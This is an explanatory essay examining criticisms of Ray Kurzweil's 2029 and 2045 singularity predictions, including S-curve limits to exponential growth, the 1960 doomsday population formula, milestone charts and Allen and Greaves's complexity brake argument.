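# Objections to Kurzweil's singularity predictions: limits to exponential growth, resistance to technology, and who would go along

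## What Kurzweil predicts and what his critics object to

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, has argued since the 1980s that machine intelligence will overtake human intelligence in the first half of this century. He predicts that by 2029 a computer will match humans across the whole range of intellectual tasks, and that by 2045 people will have merged with their machines and multiplied their intelligence a millionfold. He calls the period around 2045 the Singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes it as a time of technological change so fast and deep that it irreversibly alters human life, and says it will be neither utopian nor dystopian.

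Kurzweil gets his dates by extending measured trends, especially the falling cost of computing. His forecast is easier to challenge than most predictions about the far future because critics can identify the step they think fails.

### The argument in four steps

Kurzweil's argument starts from the price of computing. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the computing speed that $1,000, in constant dollars, would buy, using 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. This quantity, price-performance, doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He prefers it to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, because it also includes gains from better circuit design and other savings that don't come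 from smaller transistors.

Kurzweil next argues that the trend will outlast any particular kind of machine. He accepts that each way of building computers, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. But computing has already passed through five paradigms, from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits. Each time a paradigm neared its limit, he argues, research effort moved to the next one, and the chain of S-curves added up to a longer exponential. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019, and in 2005 he cited Intel's estimate of 2022. Both times he expected three-dimensional molecular circuits, most likely made of carbon nanotubes, to take over.

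He generalises this into the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolutionary processes speed up exponentially because each advance helps to make the next. He sees technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Kurzweil holds that the overall rate of technical change doubles every decade, whereas the power of information technology doubles about every year. If the overall rate doubles every decade, the twenty-first century will see roughly 14,800 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Kurzweil, who thinks the acceleration is itself speeding up, puts the figure at about 20,000.

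The evidence for the general law is weaker than the evidence on computer prices. It consists of charts of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, with shrinking gaps between them. To answer the suspicion that he chose milestones to fit his law, Kurzweil overlays fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists show the same pattern, but that could be because their compilers all recorded recent events in finer detail.

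Kurzweil bases his prediction of human-level AI partly on cheap computing. In his 2001 essay, he estimates that one brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He calls hardware of that capacity necessary but not sufficient. He expects the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, which means scanning it at ever finer resolution and extracting its principles of operation. In his 2005 timetable, supercomputers would reach the brain's capacity by 2010 and personal computers would reach it by about 2020. Good software models of human intelligence would follow by the mid-2020s. By the end of that decade, a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart.

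An error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would not change this timetable much. When computing power doubles every year, a hundredfold error moves the date by six or seven years. An error in the doubling time matters more, because twenty doublings take twenty years if each takes one year and forty if each takes two.

The last step runs from 2029 to 2045 and depends on three technologies, which Kurzweil groups as GNR: genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (mainly AI). He predicts that genetic engineering will slow or reverse ageing. Nanotechnology, the building of devices molecule by molecule, will yield robots small enough to travel through the brain's capillaries and connect its neurons to computers. After that, the machine part of a person's intelligence will at least double each year while the biological part stays the same size, so before long the machine part will do almost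 all of the thinking.

Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He told an interviewer that he had begun the first book when people did not know what AI was, and the sequel reviews nearly twenty years of progress since. He changed the subtitle from "When Humans Transcend Biology" to "When We Merge with AI" and added a chapter on how much human life has already improved. His prediction of how much intelligence will increase has also varied. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold", while in his 2024 interviews the figure was a millionfold. The larger figure is a thousand times the smaller, a difference equal to ten years of yearly doubling. The dates can be tested, but intelligence has no agreed unit, so perhaps neither figure should matter much.

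### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

Much of the quarrel is about the shape of a curve, and three shapes come up again and again.

Exponential growth proceeds at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time T never changes. Starting from y₀, the quantity after t years is

y = y₀ · 2^(t/T)

Logistic growth, the standard mathematical form of the S-curve, begins in almost the same way and then slows as it nears a ceiling K:

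y = K / (1 + (K/y₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/T))

Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that shrinks in proportion to the time remaining before a fixed date t*, and at that date the formula has no finite value:

y = C / (t* − t)

In the following example, all three curves start at 1. The exponential and logistic curves both begin with a doubling time of about one year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000, and the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in year 20 (so C = 20).

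| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 2 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 4 |
| 19 | 524,288 | 998 | 20 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | none |

After five years the exponential and logistic curves differ by about 3 percent, which ordinary measurement error would hide. After ten years the exponential is twice the logistic. The hyperbolic curve stays the lowest of the three for nineteen years, then overtakes the other two in the final months.

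Kurzweil's curve for computing is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The model in his 2001 essay assumes that the power of computers, V, is proportional to what people know about building them, W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give dW/dt = cW, where c is a constant, so W grows exponentially. He then lets spending on computing, N, grow exponentially too, so that dW/dt = cNW, which produces the double exponential. (The closed-form solution he prints for this case simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², which grows more slowly, but the curve he fits to the historical data is a true double exponential.) Anyone who thinks each advance is harder than the last is rejecting the second assumption, that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power.

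On the fitted curve, the doubling time was about four years in 1900 and fourteen months in 2000, and it will be about eight months in 2045. It keeps shrinking, but the curve has a finite value at every date, so nothing in Kurzweil's mathematics breaks down in 2045. He does introduce the word "singularity" with the function y = 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero, and *Machines of Loving Grace* treats the rate of progress as a function that breaks down in the same way. But Kurzweil states that growth will remain finite and will only look vertical to people with unenhanced brains. The objection that real quantities never reach infinity is correct, but it doesn't contradict his forecast.

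### Three meanings of "singularity"

The mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Later writers gave the idea at least three different meanings.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them in designing machines. It would design a better machine, which would design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers later restated the argument in three steps, summarized in *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity”*: there will be human-level AI; if there is, AI above the human level will soon follow; and if that happens, AI far above the human level will soon follow. Each step holds only if no catastrophe such as a nuclear war intervenes,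 and the argument includes no growth curve or date.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, emphasized how unpredictable the singularity would make the future. He argued in 1993 that once minds greater than human drive events, the old rules will no longer apply, and people living before the change cannot foresee what will follow. He expected such minds between 2005 and 2030. One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection of replies from 1998, pointed out that Vinge was combining three separate claims: that progress becomes nearly vertical, that superintelligence arrives, and that nobody can know what follows. The contributor doubted the third claim, arguing that if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to steer toward a good one.

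Kurzweil borrows from both men. He quotes them at the head of a section and expects machines to improve their own designs in an accelerating loop. But in his version people are inside the loop, because they merge with the machines, and the change comes gradually along a curve that already runs back more than a century. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2007 that these ideas pull against one another. If minds far better than ours take over research, it is odd that progress should stay on the curve that human researchers drew. And if nobody can see past the horizon, nobody can date what happens there. Kurzweil's answer to the second point is that seeing past it is difficult but not impossible. (In 2026 several AI executives used the word more loosely again, for a period that they said had already begun.)

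These differences determine which objections apply to whom. If computing stopped getting cheaper tomorrow, Kurzweil's dates would no longer hold, but Good's argument still could, because it requires only one machine that designs machines better than people do. Evidence that research gets harder faster than researchers get smarter seriously weakens Good's argument and also weakens Kurzweil's. Widespread refusal of brain implants would undermine Kurzweil's prediction that humanity will merge with its machines, but it wouldn't affect Good's argument, which doesn't depend on people volunteering. Vinge's horizon would still hold even if progress were slow and most people refused the technology, as long as greater minds came to exist somewhere and began to drive events.

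### The objections

Kurzweil devoted chapter 9 of the 2005 book to fourteen criticisms and gave each one a name. Alan, in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, reprints much of the chapter instead of answering critics himself.

| Kurzweil's name for it | What the critics hold | Kind of objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incredulity | Changes this large are not believable | It will not happen |
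| Malthus | Exponential trends run out of resources | It will not happen |
| Software | Programs improve far more slowly than hardware | It will not happen |
| Analog processing | On-off digital bits are too rigid to match the brain's graded signals | It will not happen |
| Complexity of neural processing | The brain is too intricate to model | It will not happen |
| Failure rates | Computer systems fail more often as they grow more complex | It will not happen |
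| Lock-in | Huge past investments, as in energy and transport, block change | It will not happen |
| Holism | Only biological processes can create organic forms | It will not happen |
| Government regulation | Rules will slow the acceleration and then stop it | It should or will be stopped |
| Rich-poor divide | The rich will get opportunities that others lack | Not everyone will take part |
| Microtubules and quantum computing | Consciousness needs quantum computing inside neurons | Separate dispute |
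| Church-Turing thesis | People solve problems that no computer can | Separate dispute |
| Ontology | A machine that only follows rules understands nothing | Separate dispute |
| Theism | Matter alone cannot account for the mind | Separate dispute |

Eight of the fourteen objections on the list are that the singularity cannot or will not happen, and only one concerns people who might be left out. Kurzweil also chose these opponents himself. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting on a talk where he covered much of the same material, complained that he answers common misconceptions and does not engage his strongest critics.

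Sympathisers drew up lists of their own. McCabe (2008), in *Singularity Objections*, collected objections with short rebuttals for a mailing list of singularity enthusiasts, and his part on exponential growth has eight entries:

- Extrapolating graphs proves nothing about future AI.
- Kurzweil's graphs in particular are unrealistic.
- AI belongs to science fiction and has never existed.
- People always seem to predict that big changes will fall within their own lifetimes.
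- The Singularity is the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven, in secular dress.
- Moore's law is slowing down.
- Much simpler AI, such as chess programs and self-driving cars, has been slow to arrive.
- A war, a shortage of resources or some other crisis could put the whole thing off for a long time.

All eight are arguments that the Singularity will not come, or not soon. The remarks about lifetimes and the Rapture are about the believers. They give a reason to check the dates more carefully, but a comforting forecast can still be right. McCabe answers the second entry by saying that the case for AI never depended on Kurzweil's predictions, and he does not defend the graphs. His first entry appears word for word in Sotala's (2007) *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*, where several of the other objections are about whether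 people could keep a superintelligence friendly. Sotala has since marked the page as outdated.

In the magazine GOOD, a writer from the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with making advanced AI safe, divided critics more simply into those who doubt that the Singularity is feasible and those who doubt that it is desirable. Doubts about desirability lead to the demand that people stop the transition. Kurzweil deals with that demand mostly in chapter 8, under the heading of relinquishment, which means giving up the development of a technology because it is too dangerous. The criticism about regulation is related, but Kurzweil states it as a prediction that governments will get in the way, which a person can believe without wanting it to happen.

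Some people think the Singularity is possible and don't want to forbid it, but expect most people to stay out of it. This view fits neither camp, though it was among the earliest replies to Vinge. The 1998 collection opens with the comment that "most of humanity won't take part". According to this comment, a small group might take off out of sight while most people barely noticed, and the group would still depend on everyone else for its physical needs. People may stay out because they prefer their present minds and bodies or because they can't afford new ones. Kurzweil's chapter 9 discusses only the cost.

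The four entries in the table marked as a separate dispute are about whether a machine could be conscious and whether a computer can do everything a mind does. These are questions in the philosophy of mind and the theory of computation, and the price of chips or the strength of public resistance would not settle them.

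## The objection that growth curves level off

Kurzweil and his critics agree that nothing in a finite world can keep doubling forever, but they differ on how much growth is left. Kurzweil expects growth in computing to level off only after 2045, too late to affect his forecast. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) makes the fullest case that it will level off much sooner. Theodore Modis is a physicist and business forecaster who has fitted S-curves to data ranging from oil production to AIDS deaths.

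### Modis's estimate of the growth that remains

Modis starts from the logistic law, under which growth is proportional both to the amount already there and to the room left. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply faster as their numbers rise, until the grass runs short. He finds the same pattern in epidemics, rumours and the sales of new products, and concludes that apparent exponentials are the early parts of S-curves.

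He also objects to Kurzweil's talk of a "knee", the place where a curve suddenly turns steep, because an exponential has no such place. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, an exponential is a straight line. On an ordinary scale, changing the range of the vertical axis moves the apparent bend. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but held that equal doublings can have very unequal effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 20 million, and the consequences were far larger.

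Modis accepts this looser sense of "knee" as the moment when a growing process begins to affect society seriously. He argues that this can't happen below about 10 percent of the final size, and compares a process below that level to a seedling that a rabbit can still eat. In his three historical examples, American oil production reached the knee in the early 1930s, at 7 percent of its ceiling, when cars had replaced almost all the horses. World population reached it at 8 percent, and transistors per microprocessor at about 12.5 percent. The ceiling is therefore between 7 and 14 times the level at the knee. If computing is at its knee now, as Kurzweil says, it can grow only about tenfold more. That is a little over three doublings, while Kurzweil's forecast needs about forty between 2005 and 2045.

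Modis took the microprocessor figure from Gordon Moore's expectation of three more chip generations, which would multiply the count by at most eight, and he forced his fitted curve to reach its ceiling by the late 2020s, so the figure isn't an independent measurement. The 10 percent rule also gives a poor forecast when applied to computing's past. By 1990 computers ran banks and sat on millions of desks, so anyone applying the rule then would have expected transistor counts to rise at most fourteenfold. With the two-year doubling time Modis gives, they rose about two-thousandfold by 2012.

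Modis's evidence that growth is already slowing is mixed. An S-curve fits the real gross domestic product of the United States much better than an exponential does (chi-squared, a measure of misfit, is 1,112 for the S-curve and 3,250 for the exponential), and from this he expected American growth to slow progressively after 2013. His method also had success with AIDS. Using deaths up to 1988, he forecast that the disease would level off at 2.3 percent of all American deaths, and the figures followed his curve until 1995. In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil says that economic output, epidemics and car accidents are not information technologies, so his law does not cover them. That seems right for epidemics and accidents, but it is less convincing for economic output, which Kurzweil had plotted as an exponential in his own book.

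### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

Let N be the present level of something, K its ceiling and r its growth rate at the very start. Under the logistic law the growth rate at any later time is

r(1 − N/K)

The table shows how slowly this takes effect. The last column compares the S-curve with the exponential that it resembled at the start.

| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate as a share of r | Lead of the exponential over the S-curve |
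|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 11% |
| 13% | 87% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 900% |

When a quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only a tenth. A doubling time that began at 12 months has lengthened to 13.3 months, and historical computer prices are far too imprecise to reveal this change. Steady growth therefore shows that the ceiling is probably at least ten times higher than the present level, but we can't tell from it whether the ceiling is ten times higher or a trillion times higher. Kurzweil can't infer from a smooth record that the limit is far off, and Modis needs his rule about the knee because the record alone can't establish his factor of ten.

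Modis's own fits to world population show how much the predicted ceiling can depend on the data used. His S-curve for 1900 to 2009 levels off below ten billion, but his curve for the years 0 to 2000, fitted to data at fifty-year intervals, levels off at 1.75 trillion around the year 2700. He puts the uncertainty on the larger figure at up to 75 percent either way, but even the low end of that range is more than forty times the ceiling from the shorter record. The longer record gives a higher ceiling because growth slowed only in its last few decades, and fifty-year intervals are too wide to show the slowdown.

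### The 1960 formula that sent population to infinity

Population also provides the best-known case of a growth formula that predicts a date. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot predicted that the number of people would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois and based the joking date on a serious model.

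A population N grows at the rate dN/dt = aN, where a is births minus deaths per head. For fruit flies in a milk bottle, a falls as the bottle fills, which gives the logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate. A larger population is better at overcoming natural hazards, so they let a rise slightly with N:

a = a₀ · N^(1/k)

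Solving this gives a hyperbola:

N = C / (t* − t)^k

They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population between the year 0 and 1958, and found C = 1.79 × 10^11, k = 0.99 and t* = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The typical error was about 7 percent over nearly two thousand years. On this curve the population always doubles in about half of the time left before t*. (They print the fraction as 0.445, but their own formula gives 0.503.)

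The next table compares the formula at the start of each year with rounded estimates of the actual population.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.6 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion |

The formula predicted population well for more than thirty years after publication. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still above the prediction in 1994, while IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) has it falling below from about 1993. Actual and predicted population were so close in those years that the exact date hardly matters.

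The growth rate had departed from the formula much earlier. Under the formula, it equals 0.99 divided by the years remaining, so it should have risen from 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to 3 percent in 1994. Actual growth peaked at just over 2 percent in the 1960s and had dropped to about 1.5 percent by 1994. Population had risen above the formula's prediction in the 1960s, and that lead kept the total close to the curve for a generation after the growth rate began to fall. Tests of exponential or hyperbolic forecasts should therefore check the growth rate as well as the level.

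Population growth slowed because people had fewer children, not because of hunger or crowding. As Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains, population had grown because medicine, hygiene and better food supplies kept more children alive. Once parents could expect their children to survive, they had fewer of them, and contraception and the move to cities lowered the birth rate further. Modis adds that rising living standards gave people other things they preferred to do. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a "peoplo-stat", a deliberate population control that would cut the birth rate by about half, and mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one proposal. According to IBTimes UK, the birth rate has fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level, mostly without compulsion outside China. The United Nations expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

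The formula failed because its feedback loop depended on what people wanted. Better conditions were supposed to produce more people, but at some point they stopped doing so. Kurzweil's loop, in which cheaper computing helps people design still cheaper computing, also depends on what people want, since somebody has to want the extra computing and pay for it. Modis predicts that this demand will fail, as it did for faster cars and thinner pocket calculators. He expects computing power to stop at least 25 orders of magnitude short of Kurzweil's ultimate 10^50 operations per second. That would still allow up to 10^25, a billion times the 10^16 that Kurzweil considers enough to reproduce a human brain.

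Alexander (2019), in *1960*, draws a different lesson from the failed forecast. He argues that population growth drove technology by turning extra wealth into extra researchers, and that the acceleration stopped when population growth slowed. AI might restart it by letting money buy researchers directly. This is speculation, but it shows how a stalled trend could resume if another mechanism replaced the one that failed.

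### Milestones and the missing singularity

Kurzweil's claim that all of evolution is speeding up rests on his chart of shrinking gaps between great events. The biologist PZ Myers objected that the choice of events is arbitrary, and Kurzweil answers by pointing to his fifteen lists from different sources. Modis, who collected the data, says that only twelve of them were independent. He added the dates to one list himself, another consisted of his own guesses, and another was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class. Twelve lists still make it unlikely that Kurzweil picked events to suit his law, but the compilers could all share a bias toward recent events. Modis raises this objection to his own data. When a woman told him that Facebook belonged on the list beside the Internet, he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either.

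He used the lists for a forecast of his own. From 302 events he formed 28 clusters, running from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. He defined the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all 28 were equally important. The change ΔC that a milestone brings is then

ΔC = I / ΔT

where I is the same constant for every milestone and ΔT is the gap before the next one. His measure of change is therefore just the gap turned upside down.

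Modis fitted two curves to the change per milestone, an exponential and the bell-shaped growth rate of an S-curve. The exponential put the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the S-curve put the next three in 2033, 2078 and 2146. In a 2020 update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis counted three overdue milestones, none of which had been seen. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, first published in 2022, Modis (2024) raised the count to five and took their absence as evidence that change is about to slow down. By his own account, the two curves fit the past about equally well, except at the most recent point.

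The five missing milestones are evidence against a curve that differs from Kurzweil's. That curve rises exponentially with each successive milestone, which makes it a hyperbola when plotted against calendar time. Each gap between milestones is slightly less than half the one before, so infinitely many milestones fit into a finite period ending around 2022. Kurzweil's curve for computing, by contrast, stays finite at every date. Modis also conceded that his method could easily misdate the singularity by more than twenty years, and an error of that size would move it from 2022 to the 2040s.

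The historian Michael Bess makes a similar substitution in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*. He takes Kurzweil's remark that people would repeat the progress of the twentieth century in fourteen years and then again in seven, and keeps halving the period. After fifteen steps and about 27 years, a century's worth of change fits into eight hours, which he rightly calls absurd. But if the rate of progress doubles every ten years, as Kurzweil says, the successive periods last about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and change doesn't reach that speed until about 2145. Because it would still get there eventually, Bess is right that the doubling must stop at some point, but his example doesn't show that it must stop before 2045.

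*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) treats the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet. AI emerged ten years earlier than Modis's S-curve predicted and fourteen years later than the exponential curve predicted. Based on the dates in his earlier list, the last two gaps between milestones are 45 and 28 years, so the gaps were still shrinking. He nevertheless concludes that complexity has peaked and that the next comparable milestone will come between 2050 and 2052. The decline appears only in his forecast, which also depends on his own judgment of what counts as a milestone.

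A further problem is the scale of Kurzweil's chart, which plots the gap before the next event against how long ago the event happened, on log-log axes (both are logarithmic). In "The Singularity Is Always Near", Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that such a chart shows a singularity happening "now" whenever somebody draws it. His point can be checked with Modis's dates. The table gives the gap after each milestone, then divides it by the milestone's age in 1900 and in 2000.

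| Milestone | Years to the next | Gap ÷ age in 1900 | Gap ÷ age in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, writing | 2,470 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Greek democracy, Buddha | 997 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Zero, fall of Rome | 901 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Renaissance, printing | 316 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Industrial Revolution | 123 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Modern physics, electricity | 50 | – | 0.50 |
| Transistor, DNA, nuclear energy | 45 | – | 0.90 |

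The ratio stays between 0.4 and 1 in both columns. If the ratio is roughly constant, the points on a log-log chart form a straight line heading toward a gap of zero on the day the chart is drawn. Someone in 1900 could therefore have drawn much the same line as Kurzweil and concluded that history was converging on 1900.

Kurzweil largely conceded this point. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line towards the present, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that a trend can be extended only on a linear time scale, and only if the technologies needed to continue it are available and won't saturate. He said that the log-log charts show only past acceleration. He uses "singularity" to mean something like the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see, where densities are very large but finite. These replies answer Kelly, but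 they also mean that the milestone chart doesn't support the date 2045, which has to rest on the record of computing.

Other students of long-run history think the apparent singularity is a sign that acceleration is ending. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* describes a series of milestones that fits a hyperbola with a singularity near 2027, almost the same curve as von Foerster's. Korotayev sees more reason to expect an inflection there, followed by a long-run slowdown, than an enormous acceleration. *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity* compares this with population growth, which stopped following a hyperbola in the mid-1960s. The comparison is reasonable, but a list compiled around 2000 will tend to converge on a date near 2000 for the reason Kelly gave, so the two curves may agree partly because of when people compiled the lists.

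### What supplies the next curve

Kurzweil's main defence is that computing has kept improving through several S-curves. In his reply to Modis, he complains that his book explains in five places that each technology levels off. A limit on transistors per chip is therefore a limit on only one technology. The trend he relies on is price-performance, and his chart of it, which ran to 2008, showed no slowing.

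Modis replies that a chain of S-curves can form a larger S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. Both processes ended. Within a large curve the individual steps lengthen towards the middle and shorten again towards the end, so he reads shrinking product cycles as a sign of exhaustion. A labourer who notices that the names on the computer boxes change three times as often as they used to could infer that the technology is about 87 percent used up. He applied the same reasoning to the intervals between versions of Microsoft Windows, and estimated that Windows would be 69 to 80 percent exhausted by 2012. Kurzweil takes shortening cycles as evidence of acceleration, so the cycles can't decide between them. (Release dates also depend on marketing.)

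How high the larger curve can rise matters more than whether it exists. Chemists ran out of stable elements to discover because there are only so many. For computing, Kurzweil works from the matter and energy needed to process a bit of information, and he told Modis that improvements of "trillions fold" remain. That leaves less room for growth than it seems to. A trillion is about forty doublings, so at one doubling a year, a trillionfold improvement would last from 2012 until about 2052. With the shrinking doubling times of Kurzweil's own fitted curve, it would be used up around 2045. "Trillions" is a loose figure, and a few more doublings would add a few years.

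Different predictions require the curve to reach different heights. Vinge, in a comment printed with Modis's chapter, wrote that the critical question is how much computation and software would be sufficient for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will get that far. On Kurzweil's timetable, the largest computers would match the brain's capacity by 2010. If growth leveled off after a further factor of ten, there would be enough hardware for a human-level machine by 2029, if someone found the software, but not enough to multiply human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. Bess's own example of an exponential that ends is a nuclear chain reaction, which has already caused an explosion by the time it stops because it has consumed its fuel or blown it apart.

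Physical room for improvement doesn't guarantee that anybody will find a way to use it. Kurzweil's point that research effort shifts when a technology nears its limit explains why people look for a successor, but not why they would find one in time. His 2006 rule for extending a trend requires checking whether they will, and his candidate for a successor was three-dimensional computing. By 2012 he could say that manufacturers were stacking circuits in layers for memory and image sensors. This was progress, but still a long way from the molecular circuits made of carbon nanotubes he had expected.

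Modis accepts that another curve will come, but he expects a lull of about twenty years in chips and operating systems first, with a new series of S-curves perhaps beginning slowly around 2030. A pause of that length might look small on a chart covering a century and a half, but it would move Kurzweil's Singularity from 2045 to 2065. Kurzweil's prediction requires each new technology to arrive before the previous one slows down, and at a price that somebody will pay. If each one takes more researchers to find than the last, that price will keep rising.

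## The objection that each advance is harder than the last

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that the mind gets harder to understand as scientists learn more about it, and that nobody can write the software for a thinking machine without understanding the mind. Kurzweil replied in the same magazine later that month. Economists have since found that research has become harder in many fields, including the chip industry, on which Kurzweil's forecast rests. Their figures are compatible with either acceleration or a long slowdown, depending on how steeply the difficulty rises and how much of the research can be automated.

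### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves accept that a singularity may come one day, but they object to Kurzweil's date and to the law from which he derives it. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints extracts from both articles. Allen and Greaves first argue that the law of accelerating returns only describes how fast progress went in the past, and that such laws "will work until they don't". They add that faster hardware would not be enough, because it would only run today's programs faster. A thinking machine needs much smarter software, which they claim nobody can write without first understanding the foundations of human cognition.

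AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) reconstructs the rest of the argument as three routes to the software, all of which Allen and Greaves think are unlikely to succeed by 2045. First, scientists could work out in detail how the brain works. Second, they could scan a brain and copy it, but a scan is of little use unless they know how the parts behave. Allen and Greaves compare this to having a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy, which would not be enough to simulate its flight. Third, engineers could build something equivalent to a brain from scratch, which AI research in 2011 seemed a long way from doing. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also discusses Allen and Greaves's article.

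Allen and Greaves think a "complexity brake" slows all three. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes a long passage in which Allen and Greaves contrast the brain with a computer, whose billions of identical transistors sit in regular arrays. Evolution and experience have refined each circuit of the brain separately, so a closer look reveals more variation. In the extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, they also expect discoveries to come irregularly, with unpredictable flashes of insight between long stretches of slow laboratory work, and an occasional new theory that forces a field to reconsider what it had thought settled.

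This is plausible as a description of neuroscience, but it is hard to derive a date from it. One of Kling's readers answered that the world looked hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it, and another said that Newton had uncovered complexity nobody had suspected. AI Impacts objects more generally that Allen and Greaves offer no measure of progress in brain science or AI, and without one we can't tell whether slow progress will fall short by 2045.

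Kurzweil answered the point about laws with an analogy to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule, yet the gas as a whole behaves very predictably, and he thinks the same is true of single research projects and the overall trend in computing. The analogy is weak because gas laws average over vast numbers of molecules that move almost independently, while a handful of chip manufacturers run into the same physical limits at about the same time.

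Kurzweil also denied that every circuit could be unique. He argues that the genome holds the brain's design in only tens of millions of bytes, far too few to specify some 100 trillion connections one by one. The brain's circuits must therefore repeat, and he estimates that the cortex contains about a billion similar pattern-recognising units. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) objected to an earlier version of this argument on the grounds that a brain wires itself in response to input (the visual cortex needs visual input, for example), which adds information that the genome lacks. Kurzweil grants that learning adds a great deal, but says that AI systems can learn too.

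### Software without a theory of the mind

Language models have since provided a test of the claim that understanding must come first. Engineers specify a fairly compact network design and a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numerical parameters as the network learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The artificial neurons are loosely based on biology, but nobody had to explain human reasoning before building the network. The resulting systems can converse, write working programs and answer questions across most academic subjects.

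Allen and Greaves's argument depended on all three routes staying closed, and the third has opened much further than they expected. The complexity brake may still slow neuroscience, but it did not hold back this kind of software. Cannon (2011) replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that a singularity doesn't require understanding, but he was thinking of brain scans, and the success came from text instead.

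This doesn't entirely vindicate Kurzweil, who also expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain. If a machine matches people by 2029, it will probably do so by a route that neither side put first. The brake still applies to his later date, because connecting neurons to computers inside a living brain requires knowing what their signals mean. A language model's success doesn't provide that knowledge, although a good enough AI might help researchers find it.

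### Counting innovations and researchers

In 2005, the American physicist Jonathan Huebner tried to measure whether innovation as a whole was slowing. He took more than 7,000 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate peaked in 1873 and had fallen by 2005 to about seven innovations per billion people per year, roughly the same as in 1600. American patents per person peaked in 1915.

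Kurzweil dismissed the list as arbitrary, which is fair, but his own general law also rests on lists of milestones. The futurist John Smart argued that more and more innovation happens inside machines, where historians don't notice it. A bigger problem is that the measure divides innovations by world population, even though most of the people added between 1873 and 2005 weren't doing research. Population grew more than fourfold in that period, so even a constant number of innovations each year would have appeared as a fall of nearly four-fifths.

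In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth obtained per researcher. They count effective researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. In their best-known case, Moore's law, keeping chip density doubling on its usual schedule now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

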